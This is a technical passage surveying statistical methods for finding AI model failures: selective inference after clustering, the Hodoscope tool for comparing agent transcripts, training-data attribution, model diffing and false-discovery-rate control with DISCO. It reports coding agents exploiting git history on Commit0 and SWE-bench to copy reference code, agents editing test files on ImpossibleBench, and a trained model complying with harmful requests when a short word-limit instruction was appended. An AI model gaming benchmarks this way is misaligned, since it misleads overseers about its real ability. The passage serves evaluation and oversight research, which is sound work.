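Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 prompts, whatever they contain. If a tester runs each prompt once and groups the prompts by result, one cluster of about 100 prompts will have a 100% failure rate and the other will have a 0% failure rate. A standard significance test will give a tiny p-value, yet in a second run the prompts in both clusters will fail about 10% of the time. The p-value is misleading because the test assumes that the tester chose the groups before seeing the results.

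Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) showed the same effect with distances in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They drew 100 points from a single bell-shaped distribution and applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, until three clusters were left. They then tested whether two of the clusters had the same mean. Across 2,000 such datasets, the standard test produced far too many small p-values.

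Splitting the data doesn't solve this. If a tester clusters one half and assigns each point in the other half to the closest cluster, points on the left go to the left-hand cluster and points on the right to the right-hand one. The means will differ again because the same measurements are used to assign the points and to test them. Leaving out a whole model, as Saban did, is a better safeguard because that model's results aren't used to form the clusters.

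Gao and colleagues' solution, called selective inference, accounts for the algorithm having chosen the clusters. It considers only datasets in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters, and calculates how often their means would be at least as far apart as observed if the true means were equal. To do this, it moves the two clusters together or apart along the line between their means and records the distances at which the algorithm still finds them.

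For example, take two clusters of 20 points each in two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction and means 1.8 apart. If someone had fixed the groups beforehand and the true means were equal, the probability of a distance of t or more would be exp(−t²/0.2). At t = 1.8, this is about one in 11 million. Now suppose that the algorithm finds these clusters only when their means are at least 1.7 apart. The p-value becomes

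p = exp(−1.8²/0.2) / exp(−1.7²/0.2) ≈ 0.17,

which is no evidence of a real difference.

The method assumes independent points from bell-shaped distributions with the same variance in every direction. Pass/fail results clearly violate this, and text embeddings probably do too. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) develops a version for single features that also works with k-means, and *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) deals with several pairs of clusters. These methods don't cover a pipeline like FailureScope's, which fills gaps and then applies UMAP and HDBSCAN. Even where they apply, they test for a difference in means between two groups, and such a difference doesn't show that the model has a distinct failure mode in one of them.

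### Better checks for small clusters

A permutation test for FailureScope should rerun the whole clustering on every shuffled dataset, so that the algorithm can find the best clusters there too. If the real data cluster better than all of 99 shuffled datasets, the p-value is 0.01. The shuffling should leave missing results where they are, or the test may detect only their pattern. It should also preserve the number of models that fail each question, because otherwise differences in difficulty between questions will look like structure. One way to do this is to find two models and two questions where each model passes only the question that the other fails, swap the two models' results on those questions, and repeat this many times.

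Resampling should likewise rerun the whole pipeline with a new seed each time, and measure separately how much of each cluster reappears. Small clusters can disappear from a resample even if they are real. When a tester draws 1,253 questions with replacement from the original 1,253, a cluster of ten will contribute fewer than ten draws about 46% of the time, and HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of ten would then miss it. To avoid this, the tester can lower the minimum for the resamples, or keep all the questions and change only the seed.

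Repeating the clustering with a second embedding model is another useful check, especially for the crisis study, where the researchers could also embed the replies without the users' messages. Clusters that appear with only one embedding are less certain, though a rare failure mode may be real even if some embeddings don't capture it. None of these reruns would reveal a marking error, because every version of the data would contain it.

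For that, someone has to read a sample of the failures. A tester can then avoid the circularity by testing the cluster's description on new prompts chosen without looking at the model's answers. This works for groups of any size, as long as the tester can find or write enough examples. If DeepSeek had no failures on 29 new tasks of the same kind as its ten, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate on such tasks would be about 10%. A tester who checks 25 clusters at a significance level of 5% should still expect about one false confirmation if none of the clusters is real, so the analysis also has to control the false discovery rate.

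## Comparing groups of outputs: Hodoscope and the Commit0 benchmark

Clustering puts similar outputs together, but it doesn't show which clusters a person should look at first. Comparing sets of outputs can help. If 15 models attempt the same tasks and one often does something the others rarely do, that behavior may be a failure, even if nobody has thought of a test for it. The same can be done with one model's attempts at two kinds of task, or with its answers before and after a stage of training.

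In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) call this approach distributional diffing. Their tool compares groups of agent transcripts and points a person to actions that are unusually common in one group. It is meant for when nobody knows what to search for, whereas Docent's users have to describe a behaviour before searching for it.

### From transcripts to a map of actions

An action here is one tool call, such as opening a file or running a command. Hodoscope processes the actions as follows:

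1. GPT-5.2 summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. The prompt tells it to leave out the names of files, functions and libraries, so that the same action in two different projects gets nearly the same summary.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers.
3. An algorithm called t-SNE, which like UMAP tries to keep neighbours together, places the summaries on a two-dimensional map. To stop the largest group from dominating the layout, the tool first adds slightly shifted copies of actions from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. It drops the copies before the next step.
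4. For each group g, the tool estimates the density f_g(p) at every point p on the map by placing a small bell curve on each of the group's actions and averaging the curves. It then subtracts the average density of the other K − 1 groups:

   Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{g′≠g} f_g′(p)

   The map shows areas with a positive difference in red. A reviewer can click on any point there to read the original action.
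5. For reviewers who prefer a reading list, the tool ranks the group's actions. It starts with the action that has the largest density difference, and then repeatedly adds the one with the highest score:

   score(i) = w(Δ_g(x_i)) · min_{j∈S} ‖x_i − x_j‖

Here x_i is the action's position on the map, and S is the set of actions already on the list. The weight w ranges from 0.1 to 1 where the group is overrepresented and from 0 to 0.1 where it is underrepresented. The distance keeps near-identical actions from filling the top of the list.

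Each group's density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so a group with 26,000 actions doesn't outweigh one with 7,000. Most of the cost comes from the summaries. Zhong and colleagues paid about $35 for 11,855 actions.

### Agents that copied the reference code

*Commit0* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 54 Python libraries with their core code removed, which an agent has to write again from a specification and a set of tests. The benchmark's developers removed the code by saving a new version of each library in git, which keeps every earlier version of a project, so the original code was still in the history. An agent could list the earlier versions with the command "git log", find the missing code and copy it.

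Zhong and colleagues discovered this by comparing 15 models from the OpenHands Index, a public ranking of models on software tasks. On the map, one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a conspicuous cluster of git commands. By a later count, 163 of its 940 actions (17.3%) exploited the history. After the researchers reported the problem, OpenHands, the organisation behind the index, changed its setup so that agents received only the latest version, and ran the benchmark again. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, gives the results:

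| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so OpenHands probably used Commit0-Lite, which has 16 libraries according to *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026). If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight libraries to solving three, and each of the other models solved two fewer.

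### Why the new scores are better evidence than the cluster

The cluster showed only that one model ran certain commands more often than the other models did. Programmers often run "git log" for harmless reasons, and an agent might read old code without gaining anything from it. The fix removed the history and left the specification and tests unchanged. If the score then falls by more than chance would explain, some of the earlier passes must have depended on the history. The same reasoning applied when Transluce added the missing packages to InterCode and GPT-4o's solve rate rose.

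The experiment was small, though, with 16 libraries and one run on each. If the three libraries that MiniMax-M2.5 solved after the fix were among its original eight, it lost five and gained none. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance that all five changes would be losses is 1 in 32. For a model that lost two libraries, the corresponding chance is 1 in 4. The runtimes support the explanation for MiniMax-M2.5, which took almost four times as long once it had to write the code itself. DeepSeek got faster, although losing a shortcut would be expected to slow it down.

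The table also covers only five of the 15 models, those that Zhong and colleagues describe as affected. Including models that never looked at the history would have shown how much scores change by chance between runs. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, the post that announced the tool, reports that Claude Opus also copied old code, but the table has no row for it.

Zhong and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that copying accounted for most of MiniMax-M2.5's original score. The drop in score may understate the copying, because the model could have copied a library that it was also able to write.

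### An action that a judge called routine

A similar leak was already known on SWE-bench. The first evaluation of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 used outdated test environments whose Git history included the fixes the agent was supposed to write. To test whether Hodoscope would reveal the leak, Zhong and colleagues compared 4,006 actions by iQuest with 7,853 by four other models. Only 79 of iQuest's actions (2.0%) involved "git log", but they formed a visible cluster.

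The researchers also showed one of these actions to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything about it was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step". When they added a description of the known exploit, it flagged the action. This is a single example, and the second prompt practically contained the answer. A person who saw only the command might also call it routine, because the cheating is in what the agent does with the result. The example shows how a judge can miss a new exploit that it would recognise from a description, but it can't show how often this happens.

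Zhong and colleagues tested whether adding newly discovered failures to a judge's prompt improves its detection. They used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks designed so that an agent can pass only by cheating, and added six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's clusters to a prompt that already told the judge to look for cheating. The AUC of GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.619 to 0.684, but that of GPT-5.4-mini fell from 0.967 to 0.926. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the share of cheating runs that GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples made the stronger model focus on specific patterns. They did not test other examples or a different number of them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a tester should measure a judge again after changing its prompt.

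### How much a reviewer has to read

To measure the effort saved, Zhong and colleagues ranked the actions in the group with the known problem and noted the rank of the first bad one. For Commit0 and SWE-bench, a bad action was a command that exploited the git history. For ImpossibleBench, they compared GPT-5's attempts at the unsolvable tasks with its attempts at the original ones, and a bad action was an edit to a test file. The table shows the average and standard deviation of this rank over ten repeats, each with a random half of the actions.

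| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| Without summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| With weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 ± 2 | 2 | 4 ± 1 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
| Random order | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |
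| *Share of bad actions in the group* | *17.3%* | *1.1%* | *3.3%* |

Hodoscope reached a bad action 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading did. Although the tool is built around comparing groups, the comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. When the researchers left it out and favoured the densest parts of the group's own map, the bad action's rank stayed at 1 on Commit0 and rose only from 3 to 4 on SWE-bench. On both benchmarks, the agent had repeated the same few commands so often that they formed a dense patch on the map.

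The HDBSCAN row shows a method that clusters the other groups' actions and ranks the target group's actions by how poorly they fit those clusters. On SWE-bench it reached a bad action at rank 87, compared with 29 for random order, even though the researchers chose its minimum cluster size using the known answers. An action can fit poorly because it is part of a new recurring behavior or because it is a one-off oddity, and the method can't distinguish the two. In a large set of transcripts, the oddities can easily fill the top of the list.

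Ranking a bad action near the top of the list helps only if the reviewer recognises it. The first 20 actions on Hodoscope's list for SWE-bench included an average of 1.3 bad ones, compared with 0.7 in random order. A tired reviewer could miss a single "git log", just as the judge did. The ranks also apply only if the reviewer already knows which group to read. A reviewer with 15 models and no reason to suspect any of them would have to read 60 actions to cover the first four for each.

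### Failures that the comparison misses

A failure that is equally common in all groups produces no density difference. If seven of the other 14 models on Commit0 had used the history as much as MiniMax-M2.5 did, the difference would have been half as large as if none had. If all 14 had, it would have been zero. The choice of groups therefore matters as much as the method. Comparing all 15 models' runs from before and after the fix would have exposed the failure even if all of them shared it, but only someone who already knew about the problem could have made that comparison.

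Smoothing can also hide rare failures. The bell curves in step 4 have a width of 1.06 σ n^(−1/5), where σ is the smaller of the map's two standard deviations and n is the number of actions. For iQuest's 4,006 actions, this is about a fifth of σ. If the actions as a whole formed one large bell shape, a tight cluster containing 2% of them would add about half as much density as there is at the centre of that shape. A cluster of four actions would add only 2.5% of the central density, and ordinary differences in style between models could easily be larger than that. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a failure confined to very few transcripts may not form a visible cluster.

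The map distorts density because t-SNE stretches crowded areas and compresses sparse ones. All groups share the same map, so stretching an area thins out every group there equally. This changes the size of a density difference, and therefore the reading order, but not which group is overrepresented. A worse problem is that reducing each action's 3,072 numbers to two can put unrelated actions on the same spot, where a small cluster can be hidden among ordinary actions.

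Two of the three problems were already public. Two of Hodoscope's three developers had helped create ImpossibleBench, and they adjusted the summary prompt using harmless actions from that benchmark. Only the problem in Commit0 was a new discovery, and the bad actions made up 17.3% of the target model's actions there. This is evidence that Hodoscope can reveal an unknown failure, but there is no evidence yet that it can reveal a rare one.

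### Tracing a change back to the training data

The groups can also be outputs from two stages of one model's training. Logit-difference amplification exaggerates the change between the stages during sampling, making rare new behaviours common. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) instead linked changed answers to the training examples responsible for them. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, before and after direct preference optimisation. In this training, the model sees an accepted and a rejected answer to the same prompt and learns to favour the accepted one. AllenAI used 378,341 such pairs, with GPT-4o grading the answers.

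For a prompt p, let r₀ be the answer before this training and r₁ the answer after it. Xiao and Aranguri fed both answers through the earlier version of the model and averaged its internal activations over each answer, written a(p, r). They did the same for the accepted answer r⁺ and the rejected answer r⁻ of each training pair, whose prompt is d. This gives two directions:

v_change = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀) and v_pair = a(d, r⁺) − a(d, r⁻).

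The cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. A high value suggests that the training pair pushed the model towards the new behaviour. The researchers put these similarities in a table, with prompts from real users as rows and training pairs as columns, then clustered the rows and the columns.

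In a sample of 350 prompts and 350 pairs, one cluster concerned bold headings and another concerned longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests that the earlier version had refused and the later one answered with detailed instructions. In the matching training pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so the labels were reversed.

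Xiao and Aranguri checked the harmless clusters on other prompts, which avoids testing a cluster on its own data. Across 500 random prompts, for instance, the number of bold markers per reply rose from about 1.1 to 6.1. They also drew eight larger samples and saw the same clusters by eye. They could still have missed rarer causes, because 350 pairs are less than 0.1% of the training data.

The trained model refused a harmful request on its own but sometimes complied when the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "(no more than 50 words)". On 120 prompts of this kind with 100 rollouts each, a judge rated 7.63% of the answers as harmful, compared with almost none before the training. A safety test without such instructions would have missed this behaviour.

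To test whether the mislabelled pairs were the cause, the researchers averaged the change directions of 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour and ranked all training pairs by similarity to that average. They then altered the top 30,000 and repeated the training.

| Change to 30,000 pairs | Harmful answers, pairs chosen by similarity | Harmful answers, pairs chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 2.86% | 6.67% |
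| Accepted and rejected answers swapped | 1.66% | 4.96% |

As with the Commit0 fix, the explanation is convincing because of the intervention. Xiao and Aranguri report that swapping pairs chosen by the ranking reduced harmful answers by 78%, but swapping random pairs already reduced them by 35%. The ranking therefore accounts only for the further fall from 4.96% to 1.66%. Swapping also lowered the model's score on school maths from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever pairs the researchers chose.

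A simpler method worked better for smaller repairs. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, ranking them by a language model's toxicity ratings lowered the harmful rate to 3.48%, compared with 5.13% for the activation method. But toxicity ratings help only once someone knows that the problem is toxic answers, which the researchers discovered through the clusters.

The 7.63% rate is uncertain. One person agreed with the judge on 90.6% of 500 responses, half of which the judge had flagged. Assuming the person was always right and the judge's error rates were the same in the main test, the true rate would be about 6% if all 47 disagreements were false alarms and about 25% if all were missed cases. Missed cases would change the rate more because unflagged responses are 12 times as common as flagged ones in the main test. Xiao and Aranguri do not report how many disagreements were of each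 kind. The comparison between retrained models is more reliable, since the same judge rated all of them.

### Describing the difference between two models

Few developers publish their training data or let outsiders read a model's activations. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' answers. Both start with two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real users.

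In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The researchers embed these descriptions, cluster them with HDBSCAN, and have the language model turn each cluster into one hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". They discard a cluster if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model. The other method feeds all the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for concepts that are active more often in one model's answers than in the other's.

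A judge then tested each hypothesis on answers to 500 new prompts without knowing which model the hypothesis was about. For each prompt i, its verdict J_i is 1 if the predicted model shows the behaviour more strongly, −1 if the other model does, and 0 if neither does. With n prompts, the two measures are

frequency f = (number of prompts with J_i ≠ 0) / n,
accuracy = (number with J_i = 1) / (number with J_i ≠ 0).

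Separating accuracy from frequency matters for rare failures. Kempf and colleagues compared the model Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the retrained version gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. The hypothesis that it gives shorter answers had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%. Earlier work had combined the two measures into a single score equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). The harmful advice scores 0.034 and the shorter answers score 0.73, so a tester who read the hypotheses from highest score to lowest would reach the harmless difference long before the dangerous one.

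The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but they described the same differences at different levels of abstraction. When Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the simpler method, they found that the newer one used tables to organise information. With the sparse autoencoder method, they found more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text. A direct count confirmed the change, with tables in 0.7% of the older release's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

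A version of Gemma 2 9B had been trained to assume that the user is a woman, but both methods missed this and flagged shorter answers and lower quality instead. The researchers found that the assumption never appeared in the wording of the answers to their prompts, and that few of the prompts gave it a chance to appear. Comparing answers can't reveal a difference that isn't in them, though more suitable prompts might have helped.

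Comparing the models' internals is one way around this. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a network related to the sparse autoencoder on the activations of two models at once, reserving some of its concepts for each model. One of the concepts it assigned only to Qwen3-8B represented agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and strengthening or weakening it changed the model's answers on sensitive topics. In a test on artificial data with 102 concepts that belonged to only one model, the method recovered more of them than earlier versions did but usually also produced more false positives. They consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm.

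## Controlling false discoveries among reported behaviours: DISCO

Clustering failures, comparing models and asking a language model for hypotheses all produce lists of candidate patterns, and some candidates will look real only by chance. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives a simple calculation. If a researcher tests 60 effects that don't exist and accepts every result with a p-value below 0.05, about three will pass. If two real patterns also pass, three of the five reported patterns are false.

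The false discovery proportion is the share of reported patterns that are false, or zero if none are reported. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of this proportion over repeated searches. Controlling the FDR is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of reporting even one false pattern and so misses more real ones.

### How often language-model searches were wrong

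In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured this rate for searches run by language models. They define a behaviour as a statistical hypothesis with a stated threshold. "The model writes long summaries" is too vague to test, but they can test a null hypothesis such as "when asked to summarise a famous novel, the model writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time". Rejecting it counts as a discovery.

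They set five tasks, two with text and three with images:

| Task | What the search looks for | Threshold | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | dishes whose English recipe is shorter than the French one | 10% of pairs | 900 |
| Hedging | contested topics on which the model uses no hedging words | 33% of answers | 600 |
| Cats | prompts that produce orange cats without asking for them | for example, 20% of images | 400 |
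| Handedness | activities for which the model rarely draws left-handed people | for example, 10% of images | 400 |
| Symmetry | shapes that the model mirrors well or badly | 90% of attempts | 400 |

The researchers compared five search methods. Self-report prompts the target model to describe its own behaviour. Uniform probing spreads queries evenly over a fixed list of categories, and repeated-sample probing covers fewer categories but runs each query several times. Adaptive red teaming uses earlier answers to choose the next queries. The investigator agent does the same and keeps a log of every query and answer. None of the five runs a statistical test before reporting a pattern.

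Nobody has a list of the true behaviours, so Madras and colleagues checked each reported pattern by trying to replicate it. A fresh agent, told to try to disprove the pattern, wrote 100 new queries and tested the answers. A pattern with p ≤ 0.05 counted as confirmed. With a threshold of 10%, confirmation requires at least 16 cases in 100. A pattern with a true rate of 15% would fail this test more than half the time, so some unconfirmed patterns are real.

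The researchers therefore used the Storey estimator for their main FDR figures. When the true value lies exactly at the null hypothesis's threshold, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of them exceed 0.5. Real patterns mostly have small p-values, so doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 estimates the number of false patterns. If three of ten replications give p-values above 0.5, the estimated FDR is 60%.

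| Search method | FDR, text | FDR, images | Confirmed per run, text | Confirmed per run, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 3.63 |
| Uniform probing | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 1.98 |
| Repeated-sample probing | 0.63 | 0.59 | 2.19 | 2.62 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.45 | 0.51 | 3.14 | 3.65 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 | 0.53 | 4.01 | 3.53 |

Madras and colleagues summarise the rates as 0.4 to 0.95, but individual settings vary more. On the recipe task, adaptive red teaming had a rate of 0.08 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the search and 0.83 when Gemini 3.5 Flash did. One false report put the image model gpt-image-2's accuracy at mirroring dense or fragmented patterns below 90%, but the model got 99 of 100 right in the replication.

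The replication can expose a pattern that appeared by chance. But because it used the same search model and target model as the original search, it may repeat mistakes that the search model makes consistently.

### From p-values to e-values

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A valid p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time under the null hypothesis, below 0.01 at most 1% of the time, and so on.

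An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, explain it as the result of a bet. A tester starts with £1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that give no profit on average if the hypothesis is true. The e-value is the money left afterwards. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ending with at least £50 is at most 1 in 50, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis.

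Madras and colleagues convert p-values into e-values with a formula from Vovk and Wang:

E = κp^(κ−1), for a κ between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses in advance.

The result is a valid e-value because the average of κp^(κ−1) over p-values spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 1. With κ = 0.5, the formula becomes E = 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1, 0.01 gives 5, and 0.0001 gives 50.

Converting a p-value to an e-value loses evidence. Here, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of only 5. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) uses a different formula that gives 9, but converting that back gives a p-value of 1/9, which is much weaker evidence than 0.01.

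E-values are still useful in a search because a tester can multiply the e-values from successive batches of new queries. Two batches with p = 0.01 each have an e-value of 5, so their product is 25. The product remains a valid e-value even if the tester checks it after every batch to decide whether to continue. Checking an ordinary p-value this way would produce too many false positives, because the tester could continue until a small one appeared by chance.

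### The eBH rule

Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard method for controlling the false discovery rate in 1995. A tester with K hypotheses and a target rate α sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/K. The hypotheses with the k smallest p-values count as discoveries.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced the e-value form, known as eBH. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, writes E[k] for the k-th, and finds the largest k for which

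k × E[k] ≥ K/α.

Suppose a tester has ten hypotheses and a target of 10%, so K/α = 100. The four largest e-values are 60, 50, 40 and 5, and the rest are smaller.

| k | E[k] | k × E[k] | At least 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | no |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | yes |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | yes |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | no |

The largest k that meets the condition is 3, so the tester reports three patterns. The top pattern would not have passed alone. If the tester had tried 20 hypotheses and the extra ten had also given small e-values, K/α would be 200 and no pattern would pass. A tester who tries 20 hypotheses but declares only ten therefore uses thresholds half as high as they should be.

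The proof is short. If the rule reports k patterns, each has an e-value E of at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most αE/K. Each false pattern adds 1/k to the false discovery proportion, so the proportion is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the true null hypotheses. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so with K₀ true null hypotheses the false discovery rate is at most αK₀/K. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) also derives this bound. If seven of the ten null hypotheses in the example are true, the bound is 7%.

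This proof does not require the e-values to be independent. The p-value rule requires independence or a certain kind of positive dependence, unless the tester applies a stricter correction. In a search for behaviours, the hypotheses often overlap, as "stews" and "slow-cooked dishes" do, and earlier results influence which hypotheses the search tests next.

### Half the queries for searching, half for testing

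Testing a pattern on the queries that suggested it is circular, just as testing a cluster on its own data is. Madras and colleagues first added eBH to the five search methods by splitting the query budget in half. Each method uses the first half to find and report patterns. The second half is used for new queries, divided equally among the reported patterns. The results give each pattern a p-value, an e-value and a place in the eBH ranking. With a budget of 900 queries and ten reported patterns, each pattern gets 45 new queries.

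This greatly reduced the false discovery rates, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average. They had only half as many queries to search, and some true patterns had too little evidence in the second half.

| Method, with a 10% target | FDR, text | FDR, images | Confirmed per run, text | Confirmed per run, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report + eBH | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 2.42 |
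| Uniform probing + eBH | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 1.28 |
| Repeated-sample probing + eBH | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.47 | 1.41 |
| Adaptive red teaming + eBH | 0.00 | 0.10 | 2.62 | 2.68 |
| Investigator agent + eBH | 0.02 | 0.10 | 3.03 | 2.38 |
| Batch-by-batch search, K fixed in advance | 0.01 | 0.00 | 4.39 | 4.11 |
| DISCO | 0.00 | 0.01 | 7.11 | 6.92 |
| Report at an e-value of 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 7.86 | 5.92 |

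On the handedness task, four of the five methods still had rates of 0.17 to 0.29 after the correction. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were not precise enough to verify. The proof assumes a fixed hypothesis, but if the wording is loose, the replication may test a different one.

### How DISCO works

DISCO stands for Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes. An e-process is a running e-value, here the product over batches. Instead of splitting the budget in two, DISCO tests each hypothesis as soon as a language model proposes it:

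1. A language model chooses an open hypothesis or proposes a new one. It sees the text of earlier hypotheses, how many batches each has had, and a coarse label for the evidence (weak, moderate or strong). It does not see the target model's answers.
2. The first time a hypothesis comes up, an agent fixes the statistical test, the threshold and the direction before anyone writes queries.
3. A separate model call, with no access to earlier results, writes a new batch of 20 to 50 queries.
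4. The target model answers, a program or judge labels the answers, and the test gives a p-value for this batch alone.
5. DISCO multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value, which starts at 1, by κp^(κ−1).
6. The hypothesis closes when its e-value reaches 50 or after three batches. In the experiments it also closed if its e-value fell below 0.99.
7. When the budget runs out, DISCO applies eBH with K equal to the number of hypotheses it tested.

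The last step is the main advance. The ordinary rule requires the number of hypotheses, K, to be set before the search starts. With 900 queries in batches of 30, the search could test up to 30 hypotheses, so k × E[k] would have to reach 300 for a 10% target. If the search tests only 12 hypotheses because it returns to the promising ones, DISCO lowers this threshold to 120.

Setting K afterwards is risky because K then depends on the results. A search that keeps returning to a hypothesis with lucky early results will open fewer new ones. High e-values for false patterns therefore tend to coincide with a small K, and the short proof no longer works. The coarse labels limit this problem because the search's choices can't depend on differences between e-values with the same label. DISCO builds on earlier work by Ramdas and others that separates the choice of what to test next from the summary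 of the evidence.

In the version with a single label for every e-value below the closing limit, the false discovery rate is at most

αA + MH,

where M is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows, H is the chance that a false hypothesis reaches the limit, and A is the average final e-value of false hypotheses that don't reach it. With α = 0.05, M = 30, κ = 0.2 and a limit of 50, simulations give A = 0.75 and H = 0.0026. The bound is then 0.05 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.0026 ≈ 0.12, more than twice the target. With κ = 0.5 and a limit of 200, it is 0.052.

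The experiments used a limit of 50 and a second bound, calculated after each run. This bound keeps the rate to 10% if no false hypothesis has reached the limit. Madras and colleagues expect that condition to hold about 97% of the time. Allowing for the other 3%, the overall guarantee is closer to 13%.

The proof also assumes that the target model answers each query without memory of earlier ones, so it does not cover a product that stores past conversations or changes during the test. It also assumes that the tester knows how p-values behave under the null hypothesis. If the tester knows only that they are valid, the bound becomes α + M/50, which is 70% for a target α of 10% and M = 30 hypotheses.

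### How much DISCO gained

DISCO found an average of 7.0 confirmed patterns per run across the seven combinations of task and models, compared with 4.3 for the batch-by-batch search with K fixed in advance and 2.8 for the investigator agent with eBH. The comparison with the batch-by-batch search is the fairer one because that method works much like DISCO. The prompt for the five older methods capped the number of patterns they could report, and most of them averaged 7.5 reported patterns per run on every text task. DISCO had no such cap and reported 12 on the hedging task.

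The simplest method in the table reports a pattern as soon as its running e-value reaches 10, regardless of the number of hypotheses. It did as well as DISCO, averaging 7.0 confirmed patterns with a false discovery rate (FDR) of about 1%, but it has no FDR guarantee. Each false hypothesis has up to a 10% chance of reaching that threshold, which does little harm if most proposals are true but can fill the report with false patterns if nearly all are false. In simulations where real patterns were sparse, this method exceeded the target FDR, while DISCO stayed within it. A search for rare failures is probably more like those simulations than like the recipe task.

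DISCO showed no advantage on the symmetry task, the only one whose outputs had a right answer. It confirmed 1.05 patterns per run, compared with 1.25 for the investigator agent with eBH. Madras and colleagues suggest that a language model's expectations are less useful in such an unusual domain. DISCO can test only the hypotheses that the search model generates.

### Testing for a rare failure

DISCO's batches suit behaviours that are common within the group a hypothesis describes. Model B, from the example at the start, fails on 60% of rollouts in a group that makes up 1% of prompts. If the search model proposes that group with a threshold of 10%, one batch of 20 queries will usually be enough. Nine failures give a p-value of about 0.00006 and, with κ = 0.5, an e-value above 50. In 94% of such batches, Model B will fail at least nine times. The group's rarity in the benchmark doesn't matter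 because the agent writes queries that belong to it.

A failure that is rare on every prompt is much harder to confirm. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the threshold is 0.05%. With 18,000 queries, a tester expects 18 failures at the true rate and nine at the threshold. Requiring at least 15 failures gives a 4% chance of a false positive and a 79% chance of detecting the failure. That is enough for a single test at the usual 5% level, but an e-value of 50 requires a p-value of 0.0001. With 60,000 queries, the tester needs 53 failures to reach that p-value and has about an 83% chance of seeing them. Testing this one hypothesis would therefore take 67 times the largest budget in the DISCO experiments.

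With small batches, DISCO would usually discard such a hypothesis. At a rate of 0.1%, a first batch of 30 queries contains no failures 97% of the time. The running e-value then usually falls below 0.99, and DISCO closes the hypothesis. Larger batches and a lower closing limit would help, but they can't reduce the number of failures the test needs.

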